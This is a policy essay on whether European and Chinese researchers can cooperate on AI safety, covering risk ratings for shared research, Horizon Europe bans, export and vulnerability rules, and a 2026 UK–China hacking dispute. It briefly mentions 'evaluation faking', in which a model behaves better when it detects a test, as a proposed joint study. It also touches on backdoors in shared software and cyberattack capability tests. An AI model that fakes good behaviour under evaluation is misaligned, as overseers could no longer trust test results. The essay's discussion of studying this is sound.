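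A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles and the relevant rules for each in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The principles include least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires, and interruptibility, which means that people can stop it. Chinese and European engineers could compare how they apply such principles without showing each other their models.

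### Four risks and four kinds of research

It is easy to agree that research should be shared, but harder to decide which research is safe to share with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer the most detailed public answer. They consider four ways in which joint safety work could go wrong:

- It could advance the abilities of the best AI systems everywhere, including harmful abilities.
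- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
- It could give the partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rate four kinds of research against these risks. Verification means checking a claim that someone has made about a system. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

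| Kind of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

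Protocols are best suited to cooperation because their drafters mostly write down what everybody in the field already knows. Two countries can agree on when a developer must report an accident without revealing how their models work. There is still some risk, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to adopt international standards, so a Chinese company that got its own method into one could gain an advantage over foreign competitors in China. The paper describes such abuse as the exception.

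Verification does well because the two sides can limit it to facts that both already know or have agreed to disclose. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on a certain set of data. A verifier only has to confirm or refute that statement, while an evaluator trying to discover what the data contained would learn something new. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed in advance.

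Verification is riskier when it involves hardware. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also see how its owners protect it, and a partner who helps write the checking software could build in a way to cheat. The authors suggest developing this software in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

Evaluations are riskier because good testers try to get the best performance from a model. Adding "think step by step" to a question once improved language models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a trick also shares a way to make models more capable. Infrastructure carries the most obvious risk, since a computing cluster bought for safety experiments can train a weapon designer's model just as well.

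The ratings in the table are expert judgements, and the authors did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. A protocol is safe to share partly because it contains little that is new, so the safest project may also be the least valuable. Verification could be more valuable because it could make a future treaty on AI possible, but the authors describe existing methods of mathematical proof as severely underdeveloped for language models. Research on checking how much computing power somebody has used is also at an early stage.

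More than half of the 22 authors have a European affiliation and none lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings reflect what Western researchers fear from a partner. A Chinese official might rate inspections of data centres as far more dangerous. The framework and the Singapore Consensus are also not independent, because the Singapore texts cite the paper for the idea of mutual interest, and Bengio, Mindermann and Siddiqui worked on both the paper and the 2025 consensus.

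### What an American comparison can tell Europeans

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) read more than 40 policy and company documents from the United States and China for *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. They looked for topics on which the two countries' documents already agree, and dropped those that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, published the paper.

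Documents are a convenient guide to what two sides can discuss, because officials have already approved the wording, but they are less reliable evidence of what anyone does. Even when the English texts agree, ambiguity may remain because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

The comparison's analysis of China also applies to cooperation with Europe, because Beijing has the same rules for all partners. Its analysis of the United States needs to be replaced with one covering the EU's AI Act, the Act's Code of Practice and British policy. This substitution changes the value of each of the four recommendations.

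The second recommendation carries over best to Europe. It is to discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) in standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models, so European engineers need agreed methods more urgently than American ones do. European and Chinese standards bodies also already have contact with each other.

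Third, they recommend that industry groups bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance (tracing where an image or text came from). Europe may be a better partner than the United States on this subject, because both the EU and China require developers to mark AI-generated content. But Europe has few frontier developers, so it would have to include firms that build products on other companies' models in the talks.

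The authors also want governments to discuss national security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and criminals. Britain could do this, but the European Commission would soon reach the limits of its powers. Their last recommendation is that unofficial dialogues should take up new approaches to safety, which Chinese and European experts already do.

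The document comparison puts dangerous-capability tests on the agenda for governments, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas to share. Saad Siddiqui was a leading author of both papers. The two positions are mostly compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because governments can discuss a test without running it together. Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when parties pursue agreed goals separately, and collaboration when they do the work together. Two governments can therefore coordinate on which abilities would be alarming and still run their tests in private.

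Europe's position also changes how much each of the four risks matters. American officials worry about losing a lead in AI to China, but most European countries have no such lead, so they should worry less about helping a rival catch up. The British institute is an exception because a testing method that its staff might share with a Chinese laboratory could draw on a Californian company's secrets. Funding rules, visas and export controls further limit the choice of joint research.

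### A reporting format and a cyberattack test

Much depends on the kind of research. In one hypothetical project, a Chinese and a European institute design a common form for reporting safety test results. In another, they jointly test how well a model can break into computer systems.

The form sounds dull, but its absence causes real confusion. Imagine that a model succeeds at a certain harmful task in 10 per cent of attempts. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a success rate of 10 per cent. The other gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report:

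1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

Officials who saw only the two headlines would think that the institutes had tested different models, or that one institute was lying. A common form that included the number of attempts would have prevented this. The form should also include the exact version of the model, the language of the questions, any tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were switched on, and how uncertain the result is. Testers could provide all of this without publishing the questions.

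Chinese institutions have results to put in such a form and have shown some interest in having foreigners accept them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chaired the first meeting of a standards group on AI safety. He called for work on mutual international recognition of test results, according to AI Safety in China. Recognition would go much further than a form, because each side would have to trust the other's tests. To decide whether to trust them, each side would need to know how the other got its results.

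The cyberattack test would take more steps. The partners would first build a practice network with weaknesses for the model to find. They would then give the model suitable software and try different instructions until it performed as well as it could. Finally, they would compare its success with that of human experts. Each step involves knowledge that a government might want to keep:

| Risk | Common reporting form | Joint cyberattack test |
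|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Almost none, as the form only describes tests | Some, because developers can train their models to pass a hard new test |
| Helps the rival more | Almost none, as both sides see the same form | The more skilled team shows the other how to get the best attacks out of a model |
| Exposes other secrets | Little, if the form leaves out the questions | A realistic practice network resembles a real one, and the model may find flaws that nobody has repaired |
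| Gives a chance to do damage | One side may word the form to suit its own companies | The partner gets access to testing systems and could copy or tamper with them |

The choice of partner also matters more for the second project. One vice-chair of Zhou's standards group comes from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. A European could fill in forms with him without much worry, but would hesitate to show him which instructions make a chatbot good at breaking into computer networks. Chinese officials would presumably feel the same about a British tester whose institute works with the intelligence services.

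The framework gives too little weight to the risk that a Chinese drafter, used to testing for political statements too, might add "illegal content" to the form's list of things a tester must report. European drafters could avoid most of this problem by limiting the form to test conditions and letting each side choose which subjects to test.

The need for cyber tests is nevertheless more urgent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Leaving cyber tests out of joint research because the subject is awkward would create a serious gap, and there are ways to share part of the work.

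The partners could test only whether a model refuses to help an attacker, not how good an attacker it would be. Concordia AI reported that a large Chinese state-affiliated think tank has already run tests of this kind on coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. The partners could also use only old flaws that software companies fixed long ago. Or each side could run its own secret test on the same open-weight model and exchange only the scores, using the common form, so that neither would have to give the other access to anything.

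A score alone is hard to check, though, and a government could invent one. Research on verification would help. Bucknall and colleagues describe "verifiable audits", in which outsiders can confirm that a reported result is accurate, and mention early trials of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. If these methods mature, a Chinese institute could show that a model scored 40 per cent on its test without handing over the test. The form would be useful even before the methods are ready.

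### Does safety research make models more powerful?

Some officials object to sharing even safety research that looks harmless, because it can improve a rival's AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers have used the method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following ordinary instructions, and therefore easier to sell. Militaries may also be more willing to use a better-behaved model.

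The objection is sound for some methods but does not hold for safety research in general. Researchers at several Chinese institutions removed unsafe content from a model by finding the parts of the network that hold useful knowledge, locking them, and training the model to become worse at harmful answers. According to Concordia AI, they claimed that this made the model three to four times safer and reduced its general usefulness by about 0.15 per cent. A European laboratory that helped improve this technique would be contributing little of military use.

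Withholding cooperation also has a limited effect, because scientists publish most safety research and a laboratory in Shanghai can read it as easily as one in Paris. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI drew on other countries' best practices for the framework and risk tests they published in 2025. Europeans who decline a joint project therefore mainly hold back unpublished know-how, which is worth protecting when it concerns attacks but much less so when it concerns reporting or oversight.

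The more ambitious reply is that withholding safety research leaves everyone less safe, including the country that withholds it. In the early 1960s, during the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to argue that a country in the lead can benefit from sharing a safety technology.

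Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because a European company that runs a Chinese model inherits its faults. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon found that many current methods of making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge only suppress it, and that a little retraining brings it back. Anyone in Europe who relies on such a model needs to know this, regardless of where it was discovered.

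But safety research protects others only if developers apply it. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The 2026 consensus also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases developers lacked a reason to use the research, and a regulator can sometimes give them one, while a joint laboratory cannot.

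The reply is most convincing for Europeans when a method protects people outside the country that develops the model. A European team that found a lasting way to keep weapons knowledge out of open-weight models would gain very little by hiding it from the Chinese companies whose models Europeans download.

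## Security rules and political distrust that limit cooperation

A model may behave better when it detects a test. In a 2025 preprint described by Concordia AI, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai called this "evaluation faking" and found it more often in more capable models. European testers face the same problem. A university in Shanghai, one in the Netherlands and one in Britain could study it together. They would use an open-weight model, write test conversations in Chinese, Dutch and English, send a Chinese researcher to each European partner for a year, and publish all their results.

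Hardly anyone would call this project dangerous, but it would still have to satisfy funding rules, university reviews, export controls, visa checks and several Chinese laws. The funding rules would exclude the Chinese partner before anyone considered the project's merits.

### EU research money

The partners would probably look first to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The European Commission adopted the programme's 2026-2027 plan, with a budget of more than €14 billion, on 11 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Horizon Europe*. The conditions for taking part are in the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026).

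Since 2023 the EU has barred Chinese organisations from Horizon Europe's Innovation Actions, projects that bring a technology close to the market. The new plan keeps this ban, according to AcademicJobs' *What the Horizon Europe Policy Shift Means for EU-China Research Ties*. The bigger change for scientists is to Research and Innovation Actions, which fund new knowledge and early feasibility work. Organisations in China or under Chinese control are now, as a general rule, excluded from these too, according to a summary by Corvinus University in Budapest.

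*Konec evropské naivity?* (2026), from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that three of the programme's six subject clusters are closed to Chinese organisations: health, civil security, and the cluster for digital technology, industry and space, which includes AI. A Chinese university cannot join a project in these clusters even as an unpaid partner or subcontractor, and European applicants must show that no Chinese organisation owns or controls any of their partners. The clusters on culture, climate and food remain open to Chinese partners who bring their own money.

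The Commission wants to protect intellectual property and keep European research out of Chinese weapons. According to TechRider's *Colaborarea științifică UE-China este tot mai încordată*, which relays a report in the journal Nature, the Commission points to China's "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, which covers AI, robotics and biotechnology, and its "Military-Civil Fusion" policy, which encourages the military use of civilian science. The EU and China began negotiating terms for scientific cooperation in 2019, but the talks stalled.

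Published summaries of the rules list no exception for safety research. The Commission excludes partners by country and field, so the rules would apply to the evaluation-faking project even though it would reveal nothing secret. A stricter rule bars seven universities with close ties to China's defence industry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, from all Horizon projects. One of them is the Harbin Institute of Technology. Concordia AI reported that Zhang Min, a dean at its Shenzhen campus, was a senior author of the method for removing unsafe content from a model with little loss of usefulness. A European team could not include his university in a Horizon project to improve that method.

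The ban applies to organisations, so a Chinese citizen employed by a Dutch university can still work on a Horizon project. It also doesn't restrict other sources of funding. Without the joint budget, the three universities could still do much of the research by paying for their own parts, agreeing on the same experimental design and publishing their results side by side.

In July 2026, *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026) reported on a joint research agreement for 2025 to 2027 that covers climate and agriculture. The EU has thus separated acceptable subjects from unacceptable ones, but it has not made a similar distinction within AI.

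### University reviews and visas

Even if the partners find other funding, the Dutch university has to decide whether to approve the project. EU governments adopted a Council Recommendation on research security in May 2024. Under it, universities and research funders should check for three risks: sensitive knowledge reaching a foreign army or intelligence service, a foreign state influencing research, and results being used to violate fundamental rights. The recommendation is guidance and does not itself prohibit anything. It names no country, but reviewers should consider the partner's military links and whether the partner's government deliberately merges civilian and military research. Those criteria make most Chinese partners look riskier than most others.

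The recommendation also calls for proportionate decisions, so a reviewer could approve the evaluation-faking study without any special exception for safety. But reviewers have a reason to refuse, because they may be blamed for a leak but never for research that their refusal prevented. In 2023 the Commission also named AI as one of the four technologies most likely to present sensitive and immediate risks. An anxious university may therefore refuse projects that the recommendation would allow.

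In April 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law on knowledge security screening for public consultation. It would require researchers and master's students to get clearance before working with certain sensitive technologies, and the government expected to screen roughly 8,000 people a year. The draft does not single out China and contains no general exemption for safety work. Whether a visiting researcher from China would need clearance would depend on which technologies the government put on the list.

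Britain requires many foreigners to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can do postgraduate study or research in listed subjects, which include computer science and AI. This requirement, set out in Appendix ATAS (Academic Technology Approval Scheme) of the Immigration Rules, applies to Chinese citizens but not to citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and some other countries. Officials check whether the applicant could take home knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. They consider the applicant's own research plan, so a visiting safety researcher could explain that the work involves a public model and harmless questions. But safety research has no faster route, and a refusal would stop the visit even if everyone involved supported it.

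Screening the person makes sense because a visitor who joins a laboratory for a harmless project may share an office and a server with people working on sensitive ones. The Horizon ban, by contrast, would exclude the Shanghai university even if its staff never left China.

### What researchers may send to China

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a licence to export listed dual-use goods, software and technology. Emailing listed software or technology to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does giving them access to it on a server. The list, as updated in 2025, includes some advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but it does not name AI model weights.

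The controls on technology exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work that seeks fundamental knowledge with no specific practical aim. The evaluation-faking study would easily qualify, since its model and methods are public. A team building a better safeguard could rely less confidently on the basic research exemption, because its aim is practical. Safety researchers are often in this position, so it is safer for them to publish early and rely on the public-domain exemption.

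A joint test of how well a model breaks into computer systems would face more serious obstacles. The list covers software made to produce or control "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, and the technology for developing intrusion software. However, the regulation exempts that technology when researchers report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or exchange the information needed to respond to a cyber incident. The exemption applies whatever the recipient's nationality.

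The regulation can also cover unlisted items if they are meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration, and it is unclear whether that is formal enough to trigger the military-use rule. Britain settled the question for its own exporters in 2022 by extending its military end-use controls to China.

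### What Chinese researchers may send to Europe

Under China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, the Shanghai university may need a security assessment by the CAC, China's internet regulator, before it sends large amounts of personal data or any "important data" abroad. Important data is data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

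The CAC relaxed the system in March 2024 with its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. They exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data. They also let most organisations export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. The evaluation-faking study might use a few hundred volunteers, far below the limit. An organisation does not have to apply for an assessment unless the authorities have told it that its data is important or have publicly listed the data as such.

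On paper, the CAC's rules are less of an obstacle to this project than Horizon Europe's. The Chinese partner might still hesitate to send test conversations about politics, because "social stability" is a broad term. Research on biological risks would be harder. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, says in VnEconomy's *EU cấm tổ chức Trung Quốc xin tài trợ* that Beijing has tightened its control of health and genetic data since 2021.

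China has a stricter rule for software flaws. Its regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. They have no exemption for safety testing. If the joint cyberattack test found a flaw in a Dutch company's program, the Chinese researchers could warn the company but could not tell their Dutch university colleagues until the flaw was public.

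The same regulations require makers of network products to report flaws to China's industry ministry within two days. Microsoft argued in 2022 that this requirement had probably helped Chinese state hackers exploit more unrepaired flaws. A European tester therefore has reason to worry about what happens to a flaw after telling a Chinese partner about it. The partners could agree to report every flaw to the product's maker first, which both the Chinese regulations and the EU's export exception allow. However, a maker covered by the Chinese regulations would still have to tell the ministry.

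China also restricts exports of its own technology. The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need a licence. In 2020 they added some AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, and systems that recommend personalised content. Under China's regulations on technology trade, "export" includes transfers through economic and technological cooperation, so a research agreement can need a licence even if no money changes hands. But officials apparently don't apply the catalogue to ordinary chatbots, since Chinese companies publish whole language models without visible trouble. An unpublished method from a company's recommendation system would be harder to share.

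### Who may travel

China's Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they believe the departure could endanger national security or interests. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, people with access to secrets need approval before they go abroad, and restrictions can continue for a time after they leave the job. Staff at public universities normally also need their employer's permission for official trips. These rules apply to travel to AI safety conferences as they do to any other trip.

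The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit. His reasons are not public, so his absence is weak evidence of a travel ban. Other Chinese experts still travel to Europe, and some met Europeans in Munich in February 2026 to discuss the misuse of advanced AI. The travel limits probably affect company engineers most, and they know best how Chinese frontier models work.

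Europeans may also hesitate to travel to China. Its Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" without clearly defining the phrase. A tester who asked a Chinese company for details of a model's weaknesses could not be sure whether the authorities would treat the request as ordinary research or as espionage.

| Legal text | What it restricts | Room for safety research |
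|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe work programme, 2026–27 | Chinese organisations in most health, security and digital projects | No known exception; other money is allowed |
| Council Recommendation on research security, 2024 | Nothing directly; it guides reviews | Reviewers can weigh the actual risk |
| Dutch draft screening law, 2025 | Access to listed technologies without clearance | No general exemption |
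| Appendix ATAS, Britain | Research visits in listed subjects without a certificate | No exception; officials see the research plan |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation, 2021 | Unlicensed export of listed items | Public information, basic research and repair of software flaws |
| Chinese data-flow provisions, 2024 | Export of important data, or of personal data on many people, without checks | Academic data that contains neither |
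| Chinese vulnerability rules, 2021 | Giving undisclosed flaws to foreigners | Researchers may tell the product's maker |
| Chinese export catalogue | Unlicensed transfer of listed technologies | No general exemption |
| Chinese exit and state secrets laws | Travel by people whom officials consider a risk | No exception |

### The hacking dispute of November 2026

A project can follow all these rules and still fail because an official doesn't trust the other country. Britain and China gave each other new reasons for distrust on 3 and 4 November 2026.

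On the first of those days the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review. In the review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the centre judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of their work. *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, quotes the centre as saying that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure and other strategic targets. The centre also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.

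In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent. The sentence about China describes intent and ability and does not report an attack. The review also forecasts a ransomware attack on British infrastructure using AI-powered malware by 2028. This is a separate judgement, since criminals usually carry out ransomware attacks.

The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes a prepared speech by the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, which calls Chinese activity "the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the UK faces". But Horne blamed the expected rise in incidents on weaknesses that British organisations had tolerated for too long and on their habit of "doing tech on the cheap", problems that Britain can fix without Beijing's help.

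Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that China uses cyber operations to collect large amounts of data from Britain and elsewhere, and that this data helps it train AI models, according to the Ukrainian news site Novyny.LIVE. The NCSC also believes China has made significant progress in AI despite weaker domestic chips, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In an earlier assessment of AI threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced cyber operations. It now presents China as the state best placed to do so.

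There is some evidence that attackers already use AI. A consultant in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cited the security company CrowdStrike on Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that reportedly used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are more specific than the centre's forecast.

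On 4 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that Britain had smeared China without evidence and was using an old complaint about cyberattacks to hold back Chinese AI. She said such claims would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance" (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026) and called for new rules under the United Nations.

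Mao announced no consequences, and there is no public sign that China has cancelled a meeting or stopped nominating advisers to the British-supported *International AI Safety Report*. China also had no publicly scheduled second round of the AI dialogue to call off. Her remark is therefore better evidence of how Beijing may justify a future refusal to cooperate than of damage to cooperation so far.

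In Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, Chinese software expert Xiao Xinguang, of the security company Antiy, accuses Western countries of building AI weapons while denying others the means to deter them. The article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is helping America's National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations. Xiao's complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't answer the British claim about what China intends. The same concern might make a Chinese official suspicious of a British proposal for joint cyber tests, since the British institute tests American models and Britain shares intelligence with Washington.

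An earlier dispute between Britain and China suggests that hacking accusations need not end contact between governments. In December 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies that it accused of cyberattacks, and China protested in London and Beijing. The following month the two governments were reported to have set up their Cyber Dialogue, and Keir Starmer visited Beijing. Such accusations may do more damage to research, because universities have no diplomats to repair relations and may turn down Chinese visitors.

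### Zheng's complaint, Russia and Washington

Chinese officials complained about security rules well before this dispute. In May 2025 Ambassador Zheng Zeguang told a business forum that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security", and said this could hinder scientific and technological cooperation. A Chinese government white paper on national security, published on 12 May, also opposed overstretching the concept, according to Concordia AI. The paper listed AI among the more than 20 fields covered by China's own "big security" framework.

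Each government thus objects that the other's definition is too broad, though its own is similarly broad. Britain and China still held their first AI dialogue a few days after Zheng's complaint. His point fits the experience of university researchers better than that of diplomats, because the rules on funding and visas apply mostly to researchers.

China's support for Russia has done more to damage relations overall. NATO leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine in July 2024, and the EU has put Chinese companies on its sanctions lists for supplying Russia. There is little evidence that this has affected AI contacts. Yvette Cooper raised the war in Beijing in June 2026 and also talked about cooperation on AI during the trip. No AI meeting between China and a European government is publicly known to have failed because of Russia, though discussing Ukraine leaves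 ministers less time for other subjects.

Russian hacking also gives Europeans a reason to be cautious about open models. According to ITPro, the NCSC has observed that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models instead of building their own. A European laboratory that made a Chinese open model more capable could therefore help these hackers, even if Beijing never decided to help them. This is also a reason for joint work on safeguards that survive retraining, which would make such a model less useful to the hackers.

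American pressure has affected European trade in AI hardware. After lobbying from Washington, the Dutch government tightened its licensing of ASML's chip-making machines from 2023. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told The Straits Times that American tariffs and technology restrictions had put continual pressure on the EU to align with the United States. In his view, the EU chose limited "de-risking" to avoid becoming subordinate to Washington. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, thinks the new Horizon rules resemble the American approach, VnEconomy reports. That resemblance does not prove that American pressure led to the rules, and the Commission has its own reasons for them.

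American pressure does not seem to have prevented European safety talks with China. Britain held its dialogue with China in May 2025 while the United States was tightening controls, and China itself reportedly cancelled the EU's digital meeting in 2026. The American draft letter about Pax Silica concerns membership of rival organisations, not safety talks. The United States also agreed to its own AI dialogue with China in September 2026, which makes it harder for American officials to object when Europeans hold one. The pressure is probably stronger on institutes that test American models, because they could lose access if a company feared that its secrets would reach China.

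### Should safety research be exempt?

Some of these rules guard against specific harms. If a researcher shares an attack program or an unpatched software flaw, the recipient can use it the same day. Export controls and China's vulnerability rules cover that danger, and safety researchers have good reason to want most of it covered. The British certificate is broader, but officials at least consider each applicant and research plan. Horizon's exclusion is the clearest case of a rule that also blocks harmless exchanges, because it treats a study of how a public model behaves in tests the same as a project on military chips.

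According to TechRider, Joy Zhang considers the EU's concerns behind the Horizon rule justified but the rule itself excessive. She says that theft of intellectual property is more common between companies than between researchers. Simon warns that Europe may lose access to Chinese talent, and Wu Ji, who chairs the Chinese Society of Space Research, thinks the policy could isolate Europe more than it hurts China. Wu has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Europe has reason to take it seriously in AI safety because Europeans already use Chinese models, and the people who know most about how those models were trained are in China.

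Defenders of Europe's restrictions can reply that China restricts access too. VnEconomy, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Cao Cong, a science policy specialist at the University of Nottingham, said the EU had long complained that Chinese state research programmes were not really open to Europeans. If only Europe granted an exception, this imbalance would remain.

Supporters of the security rules also argue, more convincingly, that applicants would label sensitive projects as safety research if that label exempted them from the rules. Even testing whether a chatbot refuses to help hackers requires requests that might get it to help, and an attacker could use them. A Chinese partner may be sincere and still be unable to protect what it learns, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

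This objection is strong against an exemption based on a project's declared purpose, but weak against one based on what the partners exchange. The EU's export rules, for example, already let a researcher report a software flaw to the people who will repair it, regardless of the researcher's intentions. Research funders could likewise allow joint work, such as the evaluation-faking study, that uses only published models, public test methods and results that the partners promise to release. They could exclude work, such as the joint cyberattack test, that involves attack techniques, unpublished weights or access to secure computers.

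An intelligence service could still learn something from such a project, for example which European researchers are worth cultivating, though it could also learn that from their papers and conference talks. The administrative work is a more serious problem, because somebody would have to check that a project stayed within its limits after it began.

EU governments will soon have a chance to make this change. In June 2026 they agreed part of their position on the next Horizon Europe programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. Their position calls for a "risk-based and proportionate" approach to limits on participation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules*. A narrow exception for open safety research would fit that wording. They also want the programme's second pillar, which includes the subject clusters, to support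 projects with both civilian and military uses from the start. If AI projects may have military uses, the Commission will find it harder to let a Chinese university join any of them, so an exception would have to keep open safety research in separate calls.

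## How American and Chinese progress in AI shapes European positions

European developers make few of the most capable AI models, so European governments often have to respond to what companies elsewhere release. They depend on American companies for access to the best models, and they worry about the safeguards on Chinese models that anyone can download. They also fear that strict rules will cost European companies business, and they do not take part when the United States and China discuss the risks of AI. These dependencies and concerns affect what they want from China.

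### American models that Europeans could not use

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations first, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners it named at the launch were all headquartered in the United States. A European bank still benefited when Microsoft or Apple repaired a product it used, but the bank could not use Mythos to check its own software unless Anthropic gave it access too.

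Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos. In one test, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. But it gave the British government independent evidence about a model that few people could use.

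The European Commission could not have demanded such a test in April, because its powers to evaluate models began only in August. Even now, European regulators may not have access to a model that its developer keeps off the EU market.

Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had suspended two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Users in Europe were among those affected. The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She asked for more cooperation on powerful models but said that the episode showed Europe's need for "technological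 sovereignty".

A European company that wants protection from another such order could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded. But many Europeans who run a Chinese model would still depend on American companies' computers. Amazon and other companies control 70 per cent of the European cloud computing market, according to Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*, a Romanian summary of a Bloomberg column by Lionel Laurent.

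### Chinese models a few months behind

Donald Trump said in May 2026 that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot". In January, the research institute Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese developers had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks into a single index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each level that an American model had reached.

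If those figures also applied to hacking, a Chinese model would match Mythos at about this time:

April 2026 + 7 months = November 2026 (range: August 2026 to June 2027)

This is only an illustration. Epoch's index measures general ability, and a model can be much better or worse at hacking than its overall score suggests. Developers can train for public benchmarks, which makes a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is. The index also excludes unreleased models, so the gap to the best American model may be larger than it appears.

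In July 2026 the British institute tested the hacking ability of two open-weight Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such a test shows what a model can do with the tools and computing budget the testers give it. An attacker who spends more, or retrains the model, may get better results, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model can't hack than a high score is that it can.

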